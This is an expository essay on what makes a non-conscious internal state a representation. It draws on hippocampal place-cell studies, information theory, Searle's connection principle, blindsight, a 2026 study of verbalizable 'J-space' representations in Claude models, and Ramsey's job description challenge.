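# What counts as a stored representation when its content is not verbal, pictorial or conscious

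## What a representation is, and the terms needed to ask the question

In cognitive science, neuroscience and research on artificial neural networks, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands in for something and guides what the system does by standing in for it. Most of the representations that scientists attribute to brains and machines are patterns of electrical activity or lists of numbers inside a computer, rather than sentences or photographs, and often nobody is conscious of them. These attributions are hard to check because nobody can read a pattern of firing neurons the way someone who knows a language can read a sentence, and because almost anything inside a working system correlates with something outside it.

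### The rat's map

The usual example is a rat's internal map of its surroundings. The hippocampus, a brain structure on which memory depends, contains neurons called place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is in one particular spot. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, recorded from the hippocampus of rats that learned each day which of six sand-filled wells in a square arena held food, and had to find it again ninety minutes later. Some rats started from different sides of the arena on different trials, so only the well's position in the room could guide them. Others started from the same box throughout a session and could learn a route such as "out and to the right". When curtains hid the landmarks of the room, the first group fell to near chance, while the second did as well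 as before.

Both groups had place cells, but the map-trained rats had more, and theirs tended to respond to fewer separate spots. In the ten seconds before a rat left the start box, cells whose preferred spots lay at the wells, up to a metre and a half away, were already active. The experimenters then used light to silence this part of the hippocampus in a new set of rats while they waited in the box. This made the map-trained rats choose worse but did not affect the choices of the fixed-route rats.

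So an observer could find cells tuned to places in either group, but the choice of well depended on that part of the brain in only one. Even in that group, dependence alone is weak evidence that the activity represents anything. Cutting the nerves to a rat's legs would also spoil its choices, and nobody thinks that leg nerves represent wells of sand. To be a representation and not merely a cause of behaviour, the activity must have effects that fit what it is supposedly about.

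Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, came closer to showing such a fit. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and earned sugar water by stopping and licking in a reward zone. When a mouse was only partway to the zone, the experimenters used light to switch on the place cells for that zone. The mice licked more at that point, although only about 15 of the targeted cells responded in an average session. Switching on a larger number of neurons that were not place cells produced no such increase. The extra licking would also be expected if the cells stood for reward in general or simply triggered licks. Those explanations have more trouble with a further result. When the experimenters switched on the cells for the start of the track at the same midway point, the mice ran past the reward zone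 more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells, as if they had further to go.

### Vehicle, content and error

The phrase "the rat's map" covers two things that philosophers distinguish, the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that does the representing, here the firing of a certain set of cells. The content is what the vehicle is about, here the location of a well. A vehicle can be accurate or inaccurate because it has content. The two need not have anything in common, so brief firing inside the rat's skull can represent the location of a well that has been across the arena all day.

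Format is the way content is laid out in the vehicle. The same content, such as a temperature of 20 degrees, can appear as a phrase, the height of a column of mercury or an entry in a list of numbers. Format matters because it affects what a system can easily do with the content. For example, someone who arrives by bus can use a street map to find her hotel, but not written directions from the train station. The map-trained rats passed roughly this test by finding the right well from a start box they had not used while learning the well's position that day.

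A subpersonal state belongs to a part of a system rather than to the person or animal as a whole. When someone hears "the dog that bit the postman ran away", some process in her brain has to connect "ran away" with "the dog" rather than "the postman". Linguists draw such groupings as parse trees. She understands the sentence without having conscious access to the grouping. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) treats parse trees, feature detectors and cognitive maps, rather than conscious perceptions and beliefs, as the typical representations of cognitive science.

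A state misrepresents when its content is false or inaccurate of the case at hand. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who are bad at identifying trees and represent some other tree as a beech. It also explains why a wrong answer does not show where the error occurred. If a viewer reports a 30-degree tilt as 25 degrees, her visual system may have misrepresented the tilt, or it may have represented the tilt correctly and some later process interfered.

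If the content of the activity is "this is the reward zone", the mouse that licks too early seems to have a misrepresentation that the experimenters produced on purpose. The case of the rats in the start box is less clear. A cell's firing there was false whenever the well was empty if it means "the food is in that well", but not if it means something more like "that well is somewhere to go". Gobbo and colleagues found that cells for the rat's first stop were already over-represented before the first learning trial of the day, when the rat had no evidence about where the food was. This favours the second reading. It also shows that we have to settle what a state's content is before we can call the state mistaken.

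### Active and stored states

Ninety minutes passed between learning and test, and the rat presumably did not keep the cells for the right well firing all that time. Something in its brain lasted and made the right activity possible when the rat was back in the box. An active state occurs now and can affect what happens next. A stored state persists between periods of activity. Neuroscientists mostly look for storage in the strengths of the connections between neurons.

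Rats can call up hippocampal activity for a place without being there. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) linked this activity to a virtual arena, so that a rat could travel to a goal, or move an object to it, solely by producing and sustaining the activity for the relevant location. *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* reports that rats learned to produce the activity for a location the experimenters chose, without a specific cue. Both studies measured the active state. We can safely infer that something stored lay behind it, but this leaves open whether the stored thing is itself a representation or only a capacity to produce one.

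### Information, in bits

When neuroscientists say that a cell "carries information" about a location, they can give the phrase an exact meaning. Information theory begins with entropy, the average uncertainty about which value a variable takes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between them:

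I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If Y has no bearing on X, then knowing Y removes no uncertainty and the mutual information is zero.

In an invented example, food is on the left in four trials and on the right in four. A cell fires in two of the left-hand trials and is silent in the other six. Let X be the side and Y whether the cell fires. The two sides are equally common, so the uncertainty about the side, H(X), is 1 bit. When the cell fires, the food is always on the left, so no uncertainty remains. When the cell is silent, the food is on the left in two of the six trials and on the right in four, which leaves 0.918 bits. The cell is silent in six of the eight trials, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is 0.75 × 0.918, or 0.689 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

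The calculation can also start from the cell. It fires in a quarter of the trials, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits. The remaining uncertainty about its firing is 1 bit when food is on the left, because it fires half the time, and 0 bits when food is on the right, because it never fires. The average is 0.5 bits, and subtracting that from 0.811 again gives 0.311 bits.

The agreement holds whatever the numbers, because mutual information is always symmetric. The cell carries exactly as much information about the food as the food carries about the cell. Representation is not symmetric, since the cell may represent the food but the food does not represent the cell. Yetman observes that the symmetry of information would be a problem for any account on which representing something is only a matter of carrying information about it. Pohl and colleagues derive two different numbers from mutual information. They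 divide it by the entropy of the outside variable to get what they call sensitivity (here 31 per cent), and by the entropy of the neural response to get specificity (38 per cent). But swapping the roles of cell and food only swaps the two figures, so the calculation can't establish which one represents the other.

Mutual information also doesn't identify mistakes. In two of the eight trials, the food was on the left and the cell stayed silent. Those trials lower the total, but mutual information describes the whole run of trials and doesn't classify any single one as an error. Mutual information is also extremely common. In Yetman's example, a printed map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the type of ink at the factory that printed it, but it is a map only of the streets.

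### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in an image or numerical codes for pieces of text. The network has layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number on the list by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The units' results form a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each possible next word.

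A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. The weights are the connection strengths, which start at random values and are set by training. A program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed while the activations change with each input. Activations are therefore the obvious place to look for active states, and weights for stored ones.

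Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in space. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and four thousand specify a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction in activation space is a fixed set of proportions among the units. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), that gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

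A single unit is the simplest kind of direction, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. In early work on image networks, researchers looked for content in single units, such as a unit for red or a unit for vertical edges. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now suspect networks spread each content over many units, along directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with many dimensions has room for far more such directions than the network has units.

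A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories, as a spam filter sorts mail. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Using the direction above and a threshold of 2, the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6 and counts as a yes, while (1, 1) scores 1.4 and counts as a no. "Linear" refers to the boundary between yes and no, which is a straight line in two dimensions and flat in more. A linear classifier cannot make some simple distinctions, such as whether two numbers, each 0 or 1, are different, because no straight line puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) on one side and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the other.

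A linear probe is a model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. It is a linear classifier, or a linear regression if the property comes in degrees, and it is not part of the network. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that a linear readout can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network itself contains such a readout.

### Two uses of one word

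In machine learning, "representation" commonly means any hidden activation, that is, whatever a layer between input and output produces. In that sense, networks with hidden layers have representations by definition. Yetman, following the philosopher William Ramsey, objects that the word then covers every causal step between input and output and no longer picks out anything useful. Philosophers of cognitive science mostly reserve the word for something that stands in for something else and functions as a stand-in. Williams and colleagues also use this stricter sense, and they presume that machine-learning researchers chose the word because they thought activations functioned this way. If so, the loose usage assumes that activations function as stand-ins, which researchers ought to show.

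Neuroscientists also use the word "representation" inconsistently. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers who disagree about the definition describe uses that range from a bare correlation with a stimulus to a model of the world that works even when its object is absent. One of their examples is the central pattern generator, a neural circuit that can drive walking without explicitly representing a leg. Single cells in the circuit may still correlate with the leg's position and speed. On the loose usage, those cells represent the leg, but the researchers do not find mere correlation a compelling reason to say so. Pohl and colleagues are more hopeful that neuroscientists implicitly agree on what matters, though they cite a survey by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery in which neuroscientists reported high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence of representation.

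"Feature" causes similar trouble. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a unit or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. "The network has a feature for French" may therefore mean that someone has found a particular direction in its activations, or that the network represents the language of its input. Finding the direction does not by itself show that the network uses it to represent anything.

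What must an internal state do, beyond correlating with a thing, to represent it? When a linear probe recovers a property from a network's activations, does this show that the network represents the property, or only that an observer can decode it?

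## Whether content requires consciousness, words or pictures

Some philosophers would reject both questions as they stand, because they hold that a state nobody could ever be conscious of has no content of its own. If they are right, the grouping of words in a listener's brain represents nothing, however useful it is to her, and the same is true of the hidden layers of a network that could never be conscious.

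### Searle's connection principle

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for this view in 1990. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state has content only if it could in principle become conscious. Kriegel quotes the claim as "every unconscious intentional state is at least potentially conscious". Philosophers use "intentional" to mean "about something".

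The argument depends on what Searle calls aspectual shape. A thirsty man may want water without wanting H₂O, perhaps because he knows no chemistry, although water and H₂O are the same stuff. His desire presents the stuff in one way rather than another, and a desire that presented it differently would be a different desire. In outline, Searle reasons as follows:

1. Some states have content of their own. Others only behave as if they had it, as when we say that a plant turns its leaves because it wants the sun.
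2. A state with content of its own always presents its object under some aspect, such as water rather than H₂O.
3. Facts about behaviour and neurons never fully settle which aspect that is.
4. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about neurons.
5. So an unconscious state can have an aspect, and therefore content of its own, only as something capable of producing a conscious state that has one.

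A name that someone has temporarily forgotten passes this test because she may still recall it, but the rules her brain uses to group words into phrases fail it.

Searle's premises seem to prove too much. If neurons cannot settle the aspect, and the unconscious desire is nothing but neurons, then it has no aspect while it stays unconscious. Its ability to cause a conscious desire for water gives an aspect only to the effect. Schröder (2010) makes this objection in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, arguing that potential consciousness doesn't preserve aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, adds that Searle's premises are incompatible with unconscious mental causes. Suppose a woman absorbed in a phone call walks to the tap without noticing that she is thirsty. On Searle's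 premises, only her neurons could have taken her there, though we would like to say that a desire for water did.

Critics have also disputed the claim that facts about neurons don't determine the aspect. Kurthen and Linke (2010), in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, accuse Searle of confusing three things: whether a state exists, what makes it the state it is, and how it appears to its owner. A description of neurons may omit how wanting water feels and still determine that the desire is for water. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) challenges the related assumption that only a conscious state can have a point of view.

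A state's links might also settle the aspect under which it represents something. A brain might have one internal state with links to taps, rain and thirst, and another with links to hydrogen and laboratory bottles. Both would be about water, but a man with only the first would ignore a bottle labelled "H₂O". Searle could answer that such links always allow more than one reading. That is a serious difficulty for any theory of content, but it doesn't show that only consciousness can resolve it. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's argument amounts to his being unable to think of anything else that would separate real content from fake.

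### Phenomenal intentionality

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by starting from experience. They use the term "phenomenal intentionality" for the content that a state has purely because of what it is like to be in it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the idea in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality* (2002). When someone sees an apple, it seems to her that something red and round is in front of her, and how things seem to her can already be accurate or inaccurate. Thinking has a felt side too. "Visiting relatives can be boring" strikes a reader differently when she takes it to mean that the relatives are boring than when she takes it to mean that going to see them is boring.

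Imagine someone with exactly the same experiences as a person seeing an apple, but whose brain has always been in a vat, receiving signals from a computer. It would seem to her too that there was an apple, and she would be wrong. Her state must have content to be wrong, yet it has none of the usual links to apples. She shares only the experience with the ordinary perceiver, so experience appears to be enough for content.

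This doesn't show that content needs experience. That would require ruling out other sources of content, which Angela Mendelovici tries to do in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). A popular rival theory is that a state represents whatever it reliably tracks. The visual state for blue tracks a surface's tendency to reflect certain wavelengths, but blue doesn't look like such a tendency. Mendelovici concludes that the tracking theory assigns the wrong content and that experience itself supplies the right content. If nothing else supplies content, any content in unconscious states must derive from conscious ones.

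The colour example may well be a problem for tracking theories of conscious vision, but it is less clear that the problem extends to unconscious states. We can compare the theory's answer with how blue looks because we are conscious of blue. Nobody is conscious of how a parse tree seems, so there is no appearance to check the theory against. A tracking theory could therefore fail for experience and still be right about unconscious processing. Kriegel thinks the idea that content depends on consciousness deserves more serious consideration than philosophers have given it, and that some versions of it fit with a naturalistic view of the mind.

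### States that never reach awareness

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first enter the cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Some nevertheless guess correctly what is there, a condition called blindsight. Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey studied one such man, known as GY, in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (2007). On each trial he judged whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet either a small or a large sum that he was right. He was correct on about 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50 per cent, but he placed the large bet on only about 48 per cent of the trials he got right.

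If a right answer wins the stake and a wrong answer loses it, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time gains on average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the stake per bet. GY would therefore have earned the most by always betting high. Something in his brain distinguished pattern from no pattern and guided his answers, but he apparently couldn't tell when he was right.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. GY may have bet cautiously, and the philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight is a weak, degraded form of conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. Searle can also reply that the damage blocks a state that would otherwise have been conscious. Blindsight is therefore evidence against the claim that content requires actual consciousness, but not against the claim that it requires potential consciousness.

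States that even healthy people cannot bring to awareness are better test cases. Stephen Stich described them in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), using "subdoxastic" for states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. One of his examples comes from experiments in which men looked at photographs of a woman's face that differed only in the size of her pupils. They found her more attractive with large pupils, generally without noticing the pupils. Some state in each man registered pupil size and affected what he believed about her.

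Stich observed that such states are both inaccessible and cut off from most of a person's reasoning. Suppose a speaker's brain contains a certain rule of grammar, and she also believes that if this rule is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The rule affects how she hears sentences and almost nothing else, whereas a belief with the same content would combine with her other beliefs.

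Stich's cases show that psychology needs a category for these states. Whether they have content depends on what content adds to the explanation. Most readers of the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell" stall at "fell". Linguists explain that the reader had grouped the words with "raced" as the main verb, when the sentence means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". This explanation relies on the grouping being wrong, and the reader is never conscious of it as a grouping.

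An unconscious visual state may represent an object's size correctly even when conscious experience gets it wrong. A disc looks larger among small discs than among large ones. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), cite experiments in which illusions of this kind affected what people saw and reported but not necessarily how they moved. When people reached for the disc, their fingers opened to roughly its true size. Later experimenters have disputed how much the illusion affects the hand. If the hand is unaffected, the natural explanation is that some state guiding it represents the size correctly.

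Searle would treat such explanations like the claim that a plant turns its leaves because it wants the sun. The leaves turn because a hormone makes some cells grow more than others, and plants that did this survived. Mentioning a want adds nothing to that explanation. He thinks that, likewise, a brain mechanism with a useful function produces the grouping or the grip, and there is no unconscious rule or inference.

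Someone who holds that content requires consciousness can still accept the science. Kriegel has proposed elsewhere that an unconscious state has the content that an ideal interpreter would assign to it, so that its content derives from the interpreter's conscious thought. Mendelovici allows that unconscious states track things and play useful roles, but denies that this gives them original content. On either view, one can still say that the reader's grouping was wrong and predict where the reader will stall. The remaining dispute is whether the grouping has content independently of anyone who might interpret it, and no reading experiment will settle that. Defining a representation as an internal stand-in that guides the system also leaves the question open, so one can investigate whether a state meets the definition without first settling what consciousness contributes.

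### Magnitudes, maps and vectors

An unconscious representation need not be a sentence or a picture in the head. Three other formats are common in cognitive science.

An analogue magnitude is an internal quantity that rises and falls with the quantity it represents, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer. It has no parts corresponding to words, since only the total amount matters. This makes magnitudes easy to compare and to add, since a system can add two by combining them. Exact values are hard to represent this way, and so are contents such as "not seven".

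Many psychologists think that people estimate numbers of objects in this format, because their errors have a particular pattern. Suppose the internal amount for n objects varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of w × n. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers a and b is then

Φ( |a − b| / (w √(a² + b²)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With w = 0.15, a person would tell 10 from 8 correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but 18 from 16 only 71 per cent of the time, although both pairs differ by two. For 20 and 16 the figure returns to 85 per cent, because the ratio is the same as for 10 and 8. A system that counted exactly would show no such pattern. So we can get evidence about format from mistakes, without asking anyone what their experience is like.

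In a map, the arrangement of markers stands for the arrangement of things. Twelve coordinates, two for each well, place the six wells in the rats' arena and fix all fifteen distances between them. If one well moves, changing its two coordinates corrects five distances at once, whereas a list of sentences about distances would need five separate changes. This makes detours and new routes easy to find. But a plain map cannot express "the food is in one of these two wells" without an added symbol for "or". An internal map also doesn't have to look like a map. Neighbouring place cells in the hippocampus do not generally stand for neighbouring places, so the match has to lie in how the cells' activity is related, which philosophers call a structural correspondence.

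In a distributed vector, the parts are directions that share the same units. A system can combine contents by adding their vectors, measure how similar two vectors are, and read off one content with a weighted sum while ignoring the rest. Similar contents can have similar vectors, so a response learned for one carries over to others. However, simply adding vectors doesn't record who did what. A network that adds its vectors for "dog", "bite" and "man" gets the same total whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. To distinguish the two, it needs something more, such as separate directions for the dog as biter and the dog as bitten.

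### The Jacobian lens

Language models are an interesting case because they output only words, but their internal states are vectors. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of which internal contents its Claude models could put into words. The study mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

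A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely the model is to write each one next.

The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector at an earlier layer would affect those final scores. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes. The researchers computed such tables for the position where the change is made and for all later positions, since the model might use a word only several sentences later. They then averaged over positions and over a thousand pieces of text:

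J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that produces token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the researchers rank the tokens by how strongly the activation extends along each token's direction.

The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from an effect specific to one context. In an invented example with four texts, moving along direction A raises the score for "spider" by 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Moving along direction B raises it by 0.8 in a text about webs but lowers it by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 in the others. The average effect is 0.3 for A and zero for B. If only the text about webs had been used, B would have looked like the better direction for "spider".

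Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations they can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. Variance measures how much activations differ, not how many contents they hold, so the other nine tenths aren't necessarily all representations. But the small share had a large effect on the model's answers. In one test, the researchers found a vector for a concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped in the vector for another sport before it answered. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when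 they swapped only the rest.

The J-space also affected reasoning that the model did not write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

### What the model could do without it

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared the tokens the model was about to write, to avoid simply blocking its output. The model stayed fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether sentences were grammatical and find answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question, fell to near zero under the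 strongest suppression. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below the level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell less when it could write out its steps.

The researchers describe the abilities that survived as automatic and those that failed as flexible, but the line between them is not very neat. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts bypasses the J-space. Yet performance on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, dropped sharply. Perhaps many quiz questions need an intermediate step, or perhaps recognising a fact among several options is easier than producing it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

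A more controlled experiment used eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. In one example, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and "Victor Hugo" rather than "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens picked up "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks. An observer could therefore decode the language from the J-space in each task, but only the first two tasks depended on the J-space content. For the other two, the model must have used information about the language in some other form.

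The result was different for line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the continued Spanish, because there was little in the J-space to swap while the model was only continuing the text. Still, the model needed some sensitivity to length to place the breaks, and the lens showed no sign of it in a form close to words.

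Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, because information guides behaviour without being available for report. The comparison is imperfect, because the model could report the length as soon as the question required it, whereas GY could not report what was in his blind field even when asked. The researchers suggest that the J-space holds a second, verbal encoding of content that the model already has in another form. If so, a new vehicle with the same content became reportable, while the original vehicle guided the line breaks without becoming verbal. The fact that the content was potentially reportable all along would then give Searle less support than it might seem to.

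### How much the lens leaves out

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and they find almost nothing to read in roughly the first third of the layers, possibly because the method fails there. The model may therefore be able to put content into words even when that content is missing from the J-space.

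Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), give "sheepdog" as an example of a word that may have no token of its own. They accept that the study found a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these form one unified system. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so their wide influence is not so surprising. Anthropic invited these commentaries, including one in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he independently replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. However, he expects the lens to miss some contents and produce false positives.

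Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea of a workspace from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to that theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels in the J-space, but they raise several objections to equating it with the human version:

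- In brains, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and the study did not fully demonstrate this. A later experiment went some way towards it. Given a blend of two country names, the model's early layers reflected the mixture, while layers from about 38 per cent of the way through settled on one country.
- A capacity of 25 concepts is large beside the three or four items of human working memory. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 were facets of one idea, and that only about six unrelated words were present at a time.
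- The brain's workspace should have dedicated neurons with long-range connections. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.
- Activity in the brain loops back and sustains itself, whereas each pass through the model runs in one direction. Writing a word and reading it back provides a loop of a sort.
- The model has no body and no lasting memory of particular events, and therefore probably nothing like a human sense of self.

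Researchers can disagree about experience and still agree that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache think that a theory explaining how information becomes globally available will leave nothing about experience unexplained. Butlin and colleagues distinguish global availability from experience and are highly uncertain whether the model has any experience. The absence of a word in the lens also doesn't show that a state fails to represent anything, since the model broke its lines correctly without one. Whether a system can put a state into words, whether it is conscious of that state and whether the state represents anything are separate questions.

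## What a state must do, beyond carrying information, to represent

If a state can represent something without being conscious, verbal or pictorial, some other fact about it must make it a representation. Carrying information is the obvious candidate, because a state can do that whether or not anyone notices. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on this idea in the 1980s. One of his examples was a tree trunk, whose rings carry information about the tree's age even if nobody counts them.

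### Indicators

Dretske called this relation indication. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out two versions of the definition. On the strict version, a state V indicates a condition T only if T is certain given V:

P(T | V) = 1

Very little meets this standard. Suppose a brain area that responds to faces responds just as strongly to electrical sockets, which look a bit like faces. Its activity then guarantees only that the person is looking at a face or a socket. On the strict definition it indicates "a face or a socket", and a socket can never fool it. Dretske's later version asks only that V make T more likely:

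P(T | V) > P(T)

The invented cell from the discussion of mutual information fired in two of the eight trials, both times with the food on the left. Its firing raises the probability that the food is on the left from 0.5 to 1, so it indicates "left" on either version. Its silence raises the probability that the food is on the right from 0.5 to 0.67, so on the looser version silence indicates "right", even though the food was on the left in two of the six silent trials.

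The looser version allows for error, but it is also very easy to satisfy. Like mutual information, it is symmetric, because by Bayes' rule

P(T | V) / P(T) = P(V | T) / P(V)

If one thing raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first. So if indication were enough for representation, effects would represent their causes and causes their effects. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that a person's heart rate would represent her excitement, and green leaves would represent past sunlight. Facchin adds that the level of the sea indicates the position of the moon but can't misrepresent it.

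Dretske held that an indicator becomes a representation only when evolution, learning or a designer gives it a function in a system because of what it indicates. This excludes the sea, and it also excludes the tree rings, since nothing in the tree uses their number.

### The job description challenge

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) sets out the "job description challenge", which is to say what a state does in a physical system that makes it a representation there. He compares representations with pumps. If a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical, she has described a sponge. Similarly, a theorist who calls a state a representation, but can say only that one event triggers it and that it triggers another, has described a relay.

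Explaining how a state functions as a representation is different from explaining where its content comes from. A compass needle carries information about direction because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. Ramsey thinks philosophers have often explained the source of content and assumed that this also explained how a representation works.

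A compass needs someone to read it, but a theory of the mind can't rely on an inner reader of the brain's states, because that reader's intelligence would remain unexplained. A theorist who replaces the reader with plain causes and effects may end up describing a system that represents no more than a doorbell does.

Ramsey decides whether a state represents by looking at what it does and judging whether that resembles what maps, signs and beliefs do. He doesn't rely on a definition, because he thinks definitions of representation usually let in too much. For example, the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y if a process that takes X as input behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey replies that how he digests a cold beer depends on what he has already eaten, but the beer does not designate that food. According to Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, Ramsey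 gives most weight to three features of the ordinary idea of representation: a representation is about something, it can be wrong, and its content bears on what it does.

Some scientists don't mind if their technical use of "representation" departs from the ordinary idea. The psychologist Roitblat defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded that there was no need to argue about whether animals have them. Ramsey answers with an imaginary doctor who announces a representational theory of disease and turns out to mean that viruses and bacteria make people ill. The germs do explain the illness, but not as representations. He also thinks that people who hear that an animal represents its surroundings will expect some of its mistakes to come from false representations, and will be misled if the state in question can't be false.

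### Receptors and the toy car

Many neuroscientists describe cells as detectors of edges, faces or places because those things reliably activate them. Ramsey calls such states receptors and argues that they fail the challenge. As Morgan reports the argument, an automatic tap has an infrared sensor that responds to hands and turns on the water. The handle of an ordinary tap also turns on the water, and nobody thinks it represents hands. Saying that the sensor "recognises" hands adds nothing to our understanding of how the automatic tap works.

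Dretske could reply that someone put the sensor there because it responds to hands. Ramsey thinks this isn't enough to make it a representation. A gardener may plant a tree where its shadow will cover a bench in the afternoon. She relies on how the shadow depends on the sun's position, but she wants shade, not information about the sun. If she later tells the time from the shadow, she uses the same dependence to get information. Facchin makes a similar point about the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because of that connection, but the pin doesn't represent the trigger.

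Ramsey reaches a different verdict on what he calls structural representations, which work the way maps and models do. His simplest example is a toy car that has to follow an S-shaped road. As the car moves forward, a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove inside it and turns the steering wheel. The car has no sensors, and nobody reads the groove. It stays on the road because the bends in the groove match the bends in the road, in the right order and at the right distances. Ramsey concludes that the groove stands in for the road in a way that a purely mechanical system can use.

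He also thinks that structural representations belong mostly to older theories that treat the mind as a manipulator of symbols, and that the so-called representations in theories based on neural networks are mostly receptors. Morgan disagrees about the networks. In a trained classifier, the distances between groups of activation patterns can match the similarities between the categories it has learned. That would make the network's states structural too, though one might still ask whether the network uses those distances.

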